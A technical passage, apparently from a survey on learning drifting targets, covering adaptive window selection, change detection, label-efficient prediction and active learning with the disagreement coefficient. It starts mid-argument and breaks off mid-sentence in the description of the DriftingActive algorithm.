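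This learner fails if the threshold reverses direction halfway, because no single straight line fits its path. The learner can instead fit a line to a window of recent labels. If the threshold's speed changes by at most a per round, its path stays within about am² of a straight line over m rounds. Choosing m to balance this deviation against the estimation error of about 2/m gives an error of order a^(1/3). Fitting a line therefore improves on the ordinary window only if a is well below Δ^(3/2), which is about 0.00000003 for Δ = 0.00001.

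## Adapting when the drift rate is unknown

The best window has √(d/Δ) examples, but the drift rate Δ is usually unknown. The designer of a spam filter, for example, can't know how fast spammers will change their habits next month.

### What a wrong guess costs

If the learner's window is c times the best length, the estimation error d/m is c times smaller and the drift term mΔ is c times larger, so their sum is (c + 1/c)√(dΔ) instead of 2√(dΔ). The window depends on the square root of Δ, so a guess of Δ that is wrong by a factor of 100 gives a window that is wrong by a factor of 10. The table uses d = 10 and a true drift rate of 0.00001, and omits constants and logarithms.

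| Drift rate the learner assumes | Window | Estimation error | Drift term | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 0.000001 | 3,162 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 316 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The two kinds of mistake differ more than they appear to in the table, because the drift term is a worst case, while the estimation error remains even if the target stays still. If the learner assumes a drift rate of 0.00001 and the target never moves, the window stays at 1,000 and the learner makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds. Keeping every label would reduce this to about 125.

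Sometimes no single value of Δ is right. If the target changes completely every 100,000 rounds, a learner with a fixed window of m labels keeps predicting with the old rule until half the labels in the window come from the new one, so it makes about m/2 mistakes after each change. It also makes about 10/m mistakes per round the rest of the time. With the best fixed window, which has about 1,400 labels, the learner makes about 1,400 mistakes per change, compared with about 100 if its window reaches back only to the last change.

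### Letting the labels set the window

At the best window length, the current target contradicts at most about d/2 labels in the window on average. This number doesn't depend on the drift rate Δ, and the learner can count contradictions without knowing Δ. Hanneke and colleagues used this to design an adaptive window.

Their learner gives each rule an allowance. On the most recent m′ labels, a rule may contradict fewer than

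K(d ln(m′/d) + ln(1/δ))

of them, where δ is the failure probability that the learner accepts, K is a constant, and each logarithm counts as at least 1. A rule passes on a window of m labels if it stays within the allowance on the most recent m′ labels for every m′ up to m. In each round the learner does two things.

1. It finds the longest window on which some rule in the class passes.
2. It predicts with the rule that stays furthest within its allowance on that window, measured by the largest ratio of contradictions to allowance.

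A threshold target illustrates this, with the allowance fixed at five contradictions for every window. The target has been at 0.3 for a long time and jumps to 0.7, so 40% of new examples contradict the old rule. The old rule still passes on the whole history for about 12 rounds, and the learner makes about five mistakes with it. After that, the longest window on which any rule passes contains the new labels and about 12 old ones, and the rule that passes has a threshold close to 0.7.

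The proof compares the learner's rule with the current target.

1. *The target passes too.* Let m* be the length of the longest window on which the current target passes. The target is in the class, so the learner's window is at least this long.
2. *The two rules agree on most recent examples.* The learner's rule stays within its allowance on the most recent m* labels, and so does the target. They can therefore disagree on at most twice the allowance.
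3. *They also agree on new examples.* The examples are random draws, so two rules that rarely disagree on m* of them rarely disagree on the next one. The error is at most a constant times (d ln(m*/d) + ln(1/δ))/m*.
4. *Knowing Δ would not have helped much.* The target fails on a window of m* + 1 labels. This is unlikely unless it has moved so much over that window that the drift term is at least of the same order as the error in step 3. Longer windows have at least that much drift, and shorter ones have at least that much estimation error.

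Checking every m′ improves only the logarithm. Counting contradictions on the whole window alone would also limit those on the last m* labels, but with the longer window's larger allowance. For d = 10, d ln(m/d) is 115 for a window of a million labels and 46 for a window of 1,000.

The resulting theorem holds for every distribution and every sequence of drift limits Δ_t. In each round from the second on, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times the bound for a learner that knows every Δ_t, with ln(1/δ) added to the d ln(m/d) term in that bound. To bound the expected number of mistakes, Hanneke and colleagues set δ to one over the best window length, which again depends on the unknown limits. A learner could use δ = 1/T instead. For a million rounds, ln(1/δ) is about 14, which adds about 30% to the 46 in the example.

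The constants are a bigger problem, because the proof needs K to be at least 145. With K = 145 and δ = 0.05, a learner with a long stable history would keep a threshold near 0.3 for about 4,100 rounds after the jump to 0.7. A practical version would need a much smaller K, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Comparing windows when labels can be wrong

If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a target that never moves disagrees with 5% of them. With d = 10 and an allowance of d ln(m/d) errors in a window of m labels, the true rule exceeds the allowance once m passes about 900, so the window never grows beyond that size.

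Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed the need for correct labels, answering a question Hanneke and Yang posed in 2019. They compare error rates on two windows instead of counting contradictions on one. Steady noise raises a rule's error rate on both windows by the same amount, so it cancels out.

Let D(r) be the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between a rule's error rate on the last r labels and on the last 2r. Let S(r) be an upper bound on the random error in these rates. This bound is of order √(d/r), apart from a small term. The learner starts with r = 1 and doubles r as long as D(r) is at most 4S(r) and there are enough labels. It then uses the rule with the fewest mistakes on the last r labels.

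In the proof, each window has the bound 21·S(r) plus a drift term, which is the largest gap between any rule's current error and its expected error over the window. Doubling the window lowers 21·S(r) by about 6·S(r). If the window passes the test, the drift term rises by at most about 5.7·S(r), which is 4·S(r) plus the random error in the two measured rates, so doubling does not worsen the bound. If the window fails the test, the expected error rates must differ by more than 2·S(r), so some distribution in the last 2r rounds is more than S(r) away from the current one. Every longer window contains that distribution, so the learner loses at most a constant factor by stopping.

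With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most a constant times the minimum over r of

√(d/r) + G(r) + √(ln(ln(r + 1)/δ)/r).

G(r) is the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window, where distance means the largest difference in any rule's error. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that the first two terms are unavoidable. For any limits on G(r), there is a sequence of distributions on which every learner has an excess error of at least that order with probability at least 1/8. Not knowing the drift therefore worsens the bound by a constant factor and a double logarithm. With steady drift, the bound gives the usual rate for noisy labels, (dΔ)^(1/3).

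The adaptive learner can even do better than one that uses a correct value of Δ. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the labels in two tiny intervals flip back and forth from round to round. Consecutive distributions always differ by Δ, but no past distribution is further than Δ from the current one. With Δ = 0.001, a learner that relies on Δ uses about 100 labels and has an error of order 10%. The adaptive learner can use a million labels, and its error is about 0.4%, ignoring constants.

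The test can also shorten the window unnecessarily. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.5 while the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 25%. The true rule's error rate rises by 20 percentage points, so D(r) becomes large, even though the old labels locate the threshold better than the new ones. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, analyse this effect in linear regression. When only the noise changes, distances like G(r) grow with the change in noise variance, but the best predictor stays the same. A learner that uses the whole history then attains the usual rate for data without drift.

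### Why the learner does not measure the drift

Neither method estimates Δ, and in general no method can. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss. The labels could come from one fixed distribution, with no drift. Or the target could be chosen in each round by a coin toss between two rules, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no, so that it changes completely in about half the rounds. The data have the same probabilities in both cases.

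Correct labels are not always enough to learn the drift rate. Suppose a coin flip sets the threshold to 0.5 or 0.5008, either every round or once every ten rounds. The threshold moves ten times as often in the first case, but the learner sees almost the same data in both. A uniform example lands between the two positions only about once in 1,250 rounds, so two rarely land there within the same ten-round block.

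The window tests check whether the old labels would make the fitted rule worse, which is easier than estimating the drift rate. If the target moves back and forth, the averages over long windows hardly change, so the learner can keep the old labels even though the drift rate is high.

A learner with many examples from each distribution can measure some kinds of drift. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, give the example of spam filtering, where the distribution may stay the same for a day. From n unlabelled examples per day, the learner can estimate the distance between two days to within about 1/√n, and then choose weights for old data by solving a standard optimization problem. This assumes that the same rule labels the examples on both days, because unlabelled examples contain no information about a change in the target.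 In their experiments, Mohri and Muñoz Medina supplied the true distances instead of estimating them. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) describes most earlier work as relying either on advance knowledge of the drift or on several samples from each distribution.

### Choosing among a few trained models

If the learner already has a few trained models and wants to know which is best now, it needs to estimate only their error rates, rather than one for every rule in a class. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate a model's current error by averaging its recent losses over an adaptive window.

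For each window length, the method computes the average loss and a margin of error based on the variance of the losses. It then compares this average with the average over each shorter window. The largest difference that the two margins of error don't account for serves as an estimate of the bias from old data. The method picks the length with the smallest sum of estimated bias and margin of error. Up to a logarithmic factor, the result is as accurate as the best window length would allow. If the last change was K periods ago, the result is about as accurate as averaging exactly those K periods.

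To compare two models, Han and colleagues apply the same method to the difference between their losses. With squared loss, a change in the label noise cancels out of the expected difference, so it doesn't bias the comparison. For more than two models, they run a knockout tournament.

They tested the method on two real datasets. The weekly share of machine-learning papers whose abstracts mention deep learning or neural networks changes slowly, while apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months change abruptly. The table shows the average error when the method uses an adaptive or a fixed window to choose among models.

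| Data | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers (excess error × 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartments (squared error) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window never had the lowest error, and on the paper data its error was about 40% above that of the best fixed window. But the two long windows that did best on the paper data did worst on the apartment data. A fixed window of 16 matched the adaptive window on both, though nobody could have known to choose that size beforehand. In all their experiments, Han and colleagues set the constant for the range of the losses to zero, which drops a term that their proof needs.

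*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) uses a related test to train models. It fits a model to each window and picks the longest window whose model does nearly as well on every shorter window as that shorter window's own model.

In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate a rule's current loss without using a window. They apply the Haar wavelet transform, which writes the rule's series of losses as an overall average plus the differences between neighbouring blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. Only about log₂ n of these differences affect the estimate for the latest of n rounds. The method moves each difference towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. This in effect pools blocks that differ only by noise, while large differences remain.

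This approach gives almost the same guarantee as Mazzetto and Upfal's method, with an extra factor of order log n, but the learner searches the class once instead of about log n times. That search minimizes the adjusted loss estimates, which is a different problem from finding the rule with the fewest mistakes. With a smooth loss function, the learner can use gradient descent.

In tests on a smoothly oscillating signal with a known noise level, Mazzetto and Upfal's method had a mean squared error of about 0.51, the Haar method had between 0.07 and 0.16, and a smoother wavelet did better still. Baby and colleagues ran Mazzetto and Upfal's method with its theoretical constants, which probably put it at a disadvantage. When the noise level was unknown and the signal jumped between 0 and 1, the window methods did slightly better than the Haar method. On the Dubai data, the Haar method did better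 than Han and colleagues' window when only 1% of the data was available for validation (0.0722 against 0.0790), but slightly worse with 5% (0.0736 against 0.0719).

### Seeing every label and searching the class

Most of these methods need the correct label for every recent example, and the usual ways to request fewer labels need a value for Δ. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) avoids the need for correct labels by combining labels from several unreliable sources. Its learner lengthens the window until the estimated correlations between the sources change too much.

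The search over the class is harder to avoid. It is easy for thresholds, because the learner only has to sort the examples and try each position. For linear classifiers, finding the rule that contradicts the fewest labels is intractable in general. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm needs one such search to compute D(r), if the class contains the opposite of every rule. The algorithm flips the newer half of the 2r labels and finds the rule with the lowest error rate on the relabeled examples. D(r) is 1/2 minus that error rate.

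For example, suppose the threshold jumped from 0.3 to 0.7 exactly r rounds ago. Once the labels from one side of the jump are flipped, all labels between 0.3 and 0.7 are yes. Outside that range the older and newer labels conflict, so any rule errs on half of them. The lowest error rate is half of 60%, or 30%, which is 20 percentage points below 50%, so D(r) is 0.2. A method that finds D(r) only to within a factor α can still guarantee an error at most about α² times larger.

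Ma and colleagues point out that the recent methods that work without Δ all depend on such searches and are not efficient in general. Their own algorithm for linear classifiers runs in polynomial time but needs Δ as an input.

A learner that doesn't know the drift rate can run several copies of an algorithm with different guesses. Twenty copies cover the window lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to about 500,000. If the best length is in that range, one copy's window is within a factor of √2 of it, which raises the sum of the two error terms by at most 6%. If that copy makes 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, combining the copies by weighting them according to their past mistakes adds only about 250 to the expected number. The same approach works for an algorithm that takes Δ as an input. But it bounds only the total number of mistakes, while the adaptive windows have a guarantee for each round.

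### Restarting on an alarm

Change detectors also do not require Δ. They work like the learner that restarts after a contradiction, but wait for stronger evidence that the target has changed. Han and colleagues note that work on detecting change points usually assumes only a few changes.

For a fair comparison, both approaches use the same standard of evidence, with d = 10 and correct labels. The detector restarts when every rule contradicts more than ten labels since the last restart. The window learner uses the longest window on which some rule contradicts at most ten labels. As before, the calculation leaves out constants and logarithms, and takes the estimation error after n labels to be 10/n.

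| Change over 100,000 rounds | Mistakes with the detector | Mistakes with the window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One complete change at the start | about 110 | about 100 |
| Steady movement of 0.00001 per round | about 3,650 | about 1,500 |

After a complete change, every new label contradicts the old rule, so both learners detect the change within about ten rounds and then have to learn the new target. The detector makes slightly more mistakes because it also discards the ten new labels that triggered the alarm.

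If the target moves steadily in one direction, the best-fitting rule is the target from the middle of the window, which contradicts only about ten labels in a window of 2,000. The window learner stays at that length, with an estimation error of 0.5% and a lag of 1%. The detector restarts about every 2,000 rounds despite so few contradictions. After each restart, it makes about 63 mistakes learning from scratch and about ten more from lag.

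A less sensitive alarm only partly fixes this. At this drift rate, it is best to restart about every 5,000 rounds, but the error is still 2.7%, and finding that interval requires knowing Δ. A better fix is to keep the most recent labels after an alarm and discard only the older ones. Choosing how many to keep is the same problem that the window tests solve.

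## How often to request labels

Almost all the methods so far receive the correct label in every round. From here on, the learner sees a label only if it requests one after predicting, and undetected mistakes still count. If the target moves between two requests, the learner may keep making mistakes until the next request, so the timing of the requests matters.

### Two constant rules

Suppose the class has only two rules, always 0 and always 1, and the target switches between them k times. The label of any example reveals the current target, so only the timing of the requests matters.

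A learner that sees every label and repeats the last one makes at most k + 1 mistakes, one in the first round and one after each switch. Now suppose that it tosses a coin after each prediction, requests the label with probability q, and always repeats the last label it saw. Over T rounds it requests qT labels on average. After a switch it stays wrong up to and including the round of its next request, which takes 1/q rounds on average. The switches therefore cause about k/q mistakes, and a wrong guess at the start adds up to 1/q more. Leaving out the start,

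mistakes × labels ≈ (k/q) × qT = kT.

With T = 1,000,000, k = 10 switches and 10,000 labels, q is 0.01. Each switch causes about 100 mistakes, for a total of about 1,000. Doubling the number of labels would halve the mistakes.

No other timing does much better than the coin. If a learner spaces L requests evenly over T rounds and a switch comes at a random moment, the expected wait for the next request is about T/(2L) rounds. Uneven spacing makes the wait longer, because a random switch is more likely to land in a long gap. So if there are k switches, rare and at random times, a learner that repeats the last label it saw makes at least about kT/(2L) mistakes, half as many as with the coin.

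The learner can also use the product to decide how many labels to request. If one mistake costs as much as c labels, the total cost is L + ckT/L, which is smallest at L = √(ckT). In the example with c = 1, the learner should request about 3,200 labels and expect about 3,200 mistakes. With c = 100, it should request about 32,000 labels and expect about 320 mistakes.

### Doubling intervals and regular checks

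A learner can also fix its request times in advance. The table compares five schedules for the two constant rules over 1,024 rounds. The last two columns give the number of mistakes a single switch causes when it happens at the worst moment and on average over all moments.

| Rounds with a request | Labels | Worst switch | Average switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every round | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
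| 1, 33, 65, … (every 32 rounds) | 32 | 32 | about 16 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … (the square numbers) | 32 | 63 | about 22 |
| 1, 94, 187, …, 931 (every 93 rounds) | 11 | 93 | about 47 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … (doubling) | 11 | 512 | about 171 |

The doubling schedule does worst because a switch just after round 512 goes unnoticed until round 1,024. With the same 11 labels, evenly spaced checks limit mistakes to 93.

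Doubling assumes that the longer the target has stayed put, the longer the learner can wait before checking again. When this is true, doubling saves many labels, taking 20 requests in a million rounds, compared with 31,250 for a check every 32 rounds. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* uses the same idea for prediction with expert advice. Its forecaster divides time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, and the number of requests per epoch grows very slowly. Slightly more than log T · log log T labels are enough for its regret per round against the best fixed expert to approach zero.

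A learner can have low regret against a fixed expert and still make many mistakes after the target switches. Suppose the last epoch covers the second half of the game and the target switches from 0 to 1 in the middle of that epoch. Zeros outnumber ones among that epoch's labels until the end, so the learner keeps predicting 0 and errs in about a quarter of all rounds. Its regret is still close to zero, because the rule that always answers 0 also errs in a quarter of all rounds.

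Restarting periodically limits the longest gap between label requests, and so limits the mistakes any switch can cause, whenever it comes. But the number of labels grows in proportion to T even if the target never moves. Checking only at rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on is a compromise that doesn't require knowing T. The learner requests about √T labels, and a switch causes at most about 2√T mistakes.

A learner can also combine the two by restarting a doubling schedule at fixed intervals. This wastes labels for the two constant rules. Restarting every 32 rounds takes 192 labels and allows at most 16 mistakes per switch, but checking every 16 rounds gives the same bound with 64 labels. Doubling between restarts makes sense for classes in which the learner needs many labels to find a new target and far fewer to refine its hypothesis later.

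### When an adversary picks the examples

In most classes some labels are much more informative than others, and an adversary can exploit a fixed schedule of requests. Suppose a learner on the 1,023 points requests the label in every hundredth round. The adversary shows point 1, whose label is no, in those rounds and point 512 in all others. If the learner answers yes on point 512, the adversary can choose the threshold at 700 as the target. The learner is then wrong in 99 rounds out of 100 and never sees a label that reveals the mistake.

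Requesting each label with probability q, by tossing a coin after the prediction, prevents this because the adversary cannot know which labels the learner will request. It also turns a mistake bound for a learner that sees every label into one for a learner that requests them. The learner changes its hypothesis only when it sees a label, and the rounds with a request contain at most k switches, so the restart bound applies to those rounds. With five switches on the 1,023 points, the learner makes at most 65 mistakes in them. The coin toss does not depend on whether the prediction was right, so on average a fraction q of all mistakes falls in these rounds, and the expected total is at most 65/q.

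With q = 0.01, this is 6,500 mistakes, and the learner requests about 10,000 labels in a million rounds. The projected Perceptron's mistake bound also grows by a factor of 1/q, because the target's total movement between the rounds with a request is no greater than its total movement over all rounds.

Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, introduced this kind of protocol for a fixed target in a finite class. They don't count a mistake in a round where the learner requests the label, since the learner could wait for the answer before acting. Their simplest learner predicts with the majority of the version space and, when the remaining rules disagree, requests the label with probability L/T. It makes at most (T − L) log₂ N / L mistakes for N rules, or 990 for the 1,024 thresholds with 10,000 labels in a million rounds. If all mistakes are counted, the bound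 is 1,000, the same as in the coin argument.

They also prove that if a majority-voting learner requests at most L labels on average, and L is at most N/3, an adversary can force 2T/(9L) mistakes. The adversary divides the game into 3L equal stretches and picks 3L rules, each of which answers yes only in its own stretch. It chooses one of these rules at random as the target. The learner requests a label during the target's stretch with probability at most 1/3. If it doesn't, it predicts no throughout the stretch and errs in all T/(3L) rounds.

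With a fixed number of labels, mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to T even if the target never moves, whereas a learner that sees every label makes at most ten mistakes on the thresholds, however long the game lasts. Helmbold and Panizza also found the best possible strategy for a limited number of labels. Its worst-case number of mistakes is (T − L) times a factor that depends only on N and L.

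The learner could instead request a label whenever the remaining rules disagree. On the 1,023 points, it makes at most ten mistakes, but the adversary can show point 1, then point 2 and so on, always with the label no. Each request rules out only one threshold, so the learner may need 1,023 requests. It also stops asking once a single threshold remains, so it never detects a later switch. With a moving target, a learner has to request labels from time to time even if all the remaining rules agree.

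Helmbold and Panizza describe a related model called apple tasting, in which the learner sees the label only when it predicts yes, as if it had to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. Similarly, a spam filter whose user never opens the junk folder gets labels only for the mail it lets through. For a fixed target, the best learner's mistakes in this model typically grow with √T, because it must occasionally predict yes just to get a label.

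### Adding mistakes and queries

For a target that switches between two disjunctions, Blum and Chalasani bound the sum of mistakes and queries by the number of switches plus a term that depends only on the number of features. They call their algorithm 1-competitive, a term from competitive analysis, which compares an online algorithm's performance with a limit that no algorithm could beat. Here that limit is the number of switches.

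This bound doesn't depend on T, which would be impossible if the learner saw labels only on request. The two constant rules are a special case of their problem, since an empty disjunction is always 0 and, if every example contains the first feature, the disjunction of just that feature is always 1. If the number of requests stays below a fixed limit, the longest stretch without a request grows with T, and an adversary can place a switch in it. So the sum of mistakes and requests must grow with T, at a rate of about √(kT) when the requests are timed as well as possible.

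The bound holds only if the learner finds out about its mistakes without a query, as in Littlestone's protocol. With that feedback, a learner choosing between the two constant rules needs no queries, because it can switch its prediction after every mistake. The bound doesn't apply to a spam filter whose user reports nothing unless asked.

### Learning in bursts when the target drifts

If the target moves gradually and the examples are random, one label is rarely enough, but an old hypothesis stays useful for a while. The learner can therefore work in cycles.

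1. It requests every label for about d/ε rounds and fits a rule to them, whose error is about ε.
2. It makes no requests for ε/Δ rounds and predicts with that rule. In this time the target moves by at most ε, so the error stays below about 2ε.
3. It discards the labels and starts again.

During the d/ε rounds of requests, the target moves by up to dΔ/ε. This is at most ε if ε is at least √(dΔ), which is also about the smallest error that a learner can guarantee if it sees every label. The label rate, leaving out constants, is

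(d/ε) / (d/ε + ε/Δ) ≈ dΔ/ε².

With d = 10, Δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.1, the learner requests 100 labels, then none for 10,000 rounds, which is a label rate of 1%. The table lists other choices of ε, with the average error taken as 1.5ε, halfway between ε and 2ε.

| ε | Rounds with requests | Rounds without | Label rate | Labels per million rounds | Mistakes per million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
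| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 2,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 5,000 | 3.8% | 38,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 150,000 |

Halving the error takes about four times as many labels, because the learner needs twice as many labels in each burst and needs bursts twice as often. This does not hold near the top of the table, where the approximation is poor. For the two constant rules, halving the mistakes only doubles the labels, because one label per check is always enough.

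The learner could also spread its requests out. If it requests each label with probability 0.01 and keeps the last 100, its window covers about 10,000 rounds. The estimation error is again about 10%, and the labels are 5,000 rounds old on average, which adds at most 5%. The total is 15%, the same as with bursts.

If the target jumps suddenly just after a burst of requests, the learner can miss the change for 10,000 rounds. Spread-out requests reveal it sooner. If the jump changes 40% of the labels, then over the next 1,000 rounds or so, about four of the ten requested labels contradict the old rule. But a learner that always uses the last 100 labels doesn't switch to the new rule until about half of them come from after the jump, which takes about 5,000 rounds. It would have to shorten its window to benefit from the earlier warning.

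Hanneke and colleagues point out that batches help here. In their algorithm for linear classifiers, labels affect only the predictors trained in the same batch, so each jump adds at most about √(d/Δ) mistakes, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, √(d/Δ) is about 1,000.

### Why long gaps limit accuracy

A gap of ε/Δ rounds without labels is too long for any learner that has to keep its error well below ε. Suppose the examples are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the learner knows the threshold's position when the gap begins. The adversary tosses a coin once to choose a direction, up or down, and moves the threshold by Δ in that direction every round.

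After i rounds without labels, the two possible positions of the threshold are 2iΔ apart, so the next example falls between them with probability 2iΔ. The learner can only guess which way the threshold moved and is wrong on half of these examples, so its error is at least iΔ. This lower bound reaches ε at the end of the gap and averages about ε/2 over the gap. With Δ = 0.00001 and a gap of 10,000 rounds, no learner can guarantee an error below 10% at the end, however many labels it saw before the gap.

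To guarantee an error of ε in every round, a learner must therefore request at least about one label every ε/Δ rounds. For ε = 0.1, this is only 100 labels in a million rounds, while the bursts use about 10,000. The bound includes only the labels needed to notice that the target has moved, while the bursts also include those needed to locate it. Choosing informative examples to label can reduce this difference.

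### Limited labels and shifting comparators

Most published work on label-efficient prediction measures regret against one fixed expert and allows every expert to be wrong at times. The forecaster in *Prediction Learning and Games* requests each label with probability m/T, where m is the number of labels it can request over T rounds. It divides each observed loss by this probability and counts the rest as zero, so its loss estimates are correct on average. With N experts, its expected regret is at most T√(2 ln N / m). For 1,024 experts, a million rounds and 10,000 labels, this bound is about 37,000 more mistakes than the best expert makes, compared with about 3,700 when every label is requested.

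Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on regret when the learner sees only a limited number of labels. For two experts, one always predicting 0 and the other always predicting 1, the textbook gives a lower bound of 0.14·T/√m for T rounds and m labels. The adversary chooses each label by tossing a coin with a bias of 1/(4√m) towards one side. After seeing m labels, the learner has at least a 28% chance of picking the wrong side, which adds 1/(2√m) expected mistakes per round. The best achievable regret per round therefore depends on the number of labels, not on the length of the game.

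Other results improve on this when the feedback or the data are favourable. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query reveals the best action before the learner chooses. The learner is never wrong in a queried round, while even the best expert sometimes is, so each query can reduce the regret. With 100,000 queries in a million rounds and 1,024 experts, the regret bound falls from about 24,000 to about 1,400. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) varies the probability of requesting a label with the situation. In its simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, the forecaster requested far fewer than 50,000 labels, and its regret was only slightly higher than with all of them.

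All these guarantees are for a fixed comparator. *The on-line shortest path problem under partial monitoring* (2007) covers both limited labels and a changing comparator, but in separate extensions of its algorithm. For experts the two are easy to combine, because the proofs for the forecaster and for fixed share both track the total weight. The regret against a comparator with k switches is then at most T√(2B/m), where B replaces ln N in the fixed-share bound. For five switches among 1,024 thresholds in a million rounds, B is about 108. With 10,000 labels the bound is about 147,000 mistakes above the comparator's, much weaker than the 6,500 for correct labels.

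*Learning from Snapshots of Discrete and Continuous Data Streams* (2024) measures difficulty by defining a variant of the Littlestone dimension that depends on how many queries the learner has left. Between queries, the adversary may choose any labels that contradict the learner's predictions, as long as the labels fit some pattern in a known collection.

Li and Li (2025) study limited feedback and gradual change together in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*. In each round of a bandit problem, the learner chooses one of K options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward. In their setting, the learner sees the reward of its chosen arm only if it uses one of its m queries. The expected rewards can change every round, but their total variation over T rounds is at most V. Their algorithm's regret is T(KV/m)^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors, and they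 prove a lower bound of the same order.

The calculation with bursts gives the same formula. Because rewards are random, estimating K arms to within ε takes about K/ε² queries instead of d/ε. The rewards move by V/T per round on average, so the estimates stay accurate for about εT/V rounds. Dividing the queries by the rounds gives a query rate of KV/(ε³T), and setting this equal to m/T gives ε = (KV/m)^(1/3). With two arms, V = 10 and a million rounds, 100,000 queries give a regret of about 58,000, compared with about 27,000 for a query in every round. Cutting the queries by a factor of ten only roughly doubles the regret, whereas for the two constant rules it multiplies the mistakes by ten.

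Their algorithm doesn't need V as an input, but it does need the number of queries in advance. It runs copies of a standard bandit algorithm on several time scales. Each copy starts with a batch of queries, then plays the arms in the same proportions without feedback. Short copies start at random moments and interrupt the long ones, so the algorithm is unlikely to go more than T/√m rounds (about 3,200 in the example) without a query. It adds queries if it falls behind an even pace of queries, and restarts if the observed rewards no longer fit its estimates.

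## Which labels to request

A learner that works in bursts requests every label while it is learning, although it could infer many of them. If it knows that the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.5, it doesn't need the label of an example at 0.9. Active learning is the study of learners that choose which labels to request. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows how many labels this can save when learning a threshold. A learner given randomly chosen labelled examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reach an error of ε, while one that picks its examples can reach the same error with about log(1/ε), much as in binary search.

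### Requesting only where the rules disagree

Suppose first that the target is fixed, all labels are correct and the examples are random draws. In a method from Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, the learner keeps a version space and requests a label only if two rules in it disagree on the new example. When all the rules agree, the learner already knows the label, because the target is one of them. Its version space is therefore the same as if it had seen every label. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, regards this method as the least one could expect of an active learner.

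When the target is a threshold and the examples are uniform, the rules still consistent with the labels disagree only in the gap between the highest example labeled no and the lowest labeled yes. The learner requests a label only when an example falls in this gap, whose expected length after n rounds is at most 2/(n+1). Over a million rounds, it therefore requests about 28 labels and makes at most about 28 mistakes on average.

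### The disagreement coefficient

The region of disagreement of a set of rules V, written DIS(V), is the set of examples on which at least two rules in V give different labels. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, describes it equivalently as the set of single points that V shatters.

The label rate depends on how fast this region shrinks as the learner closes in on the target. Let B(h, r) be the set of rules in the class that disagree with h on at most a fraction r of random examples. The disagreement coefficient of h is

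θ_h(r₀) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r over all r above r₀.

If every remaining rule is within r of the target, the learner requests the next label with probability at most θr and makes a mistake with probability at most r.

For thresholds with uniform examples, the rules within r of a threshold at z are the thresholds between z − r and z + r. For each example in that range, at least two of these rules disagree. The range has probability 2r, so θ = 2. θ is at most 2 for any other distribution, because the region where the rules disagree has probability at most r on each side of z.

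For the rule that answers yes between a and b, again with uniform examples, Hanneke gives θ as the larger of 4 and 1/(b − a). An interval of length 0.5 has θ = 4, but one of length 0.01 has θ = 100. Short intervals have a large θ because, once r exceeds the length of the target interval, tiny intervals anywhere on the line are within r of it, and the region of disagreement is the whole line. For halfspaces through the origin, with examples uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, θ is between (π/4)√d and π√d, or between about 8 and 31 when d = 100.

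### Allowing for drift

The simple method fails when the target moves. Suppose the learner has narrowed the threshold to between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and the target then drifts to 0.51. The learner never requests the label of an example at 0.505 and records it as a yes, although the correct label is now no.

Hanneke and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called DriftingActive, which takes the VC dimension d and the drift rate Δ as inputs.

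1. The learner divides the rounds into batches of M rounds, where M is a constant times √(d/Δ), rounded up to a power of two. At the start of each batch, every rule in the class is back in the version space. The learner predicts the first label with any rule and doesn't request it.
2. It divides the rest of the batch into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. The last epoch is half the batch.
3. During an epoch it predicts with one fixed rule from the version space. It requests a label only if the example lies in the region of disagreement, which also stays fixed until the epoch ends.
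4. At the end of the epoch it counts how many of that epoch's labels each remaining rule contradicts. The rule with the fewest contradictions makes the predictions in the next epoch. The learner eliminates every rule that has more than T̂_k contradictions above this minimum.
5. After the last epoch it discards everything and starts the next batch.

For epoch k, which has 2^k rounds, the tolerance is

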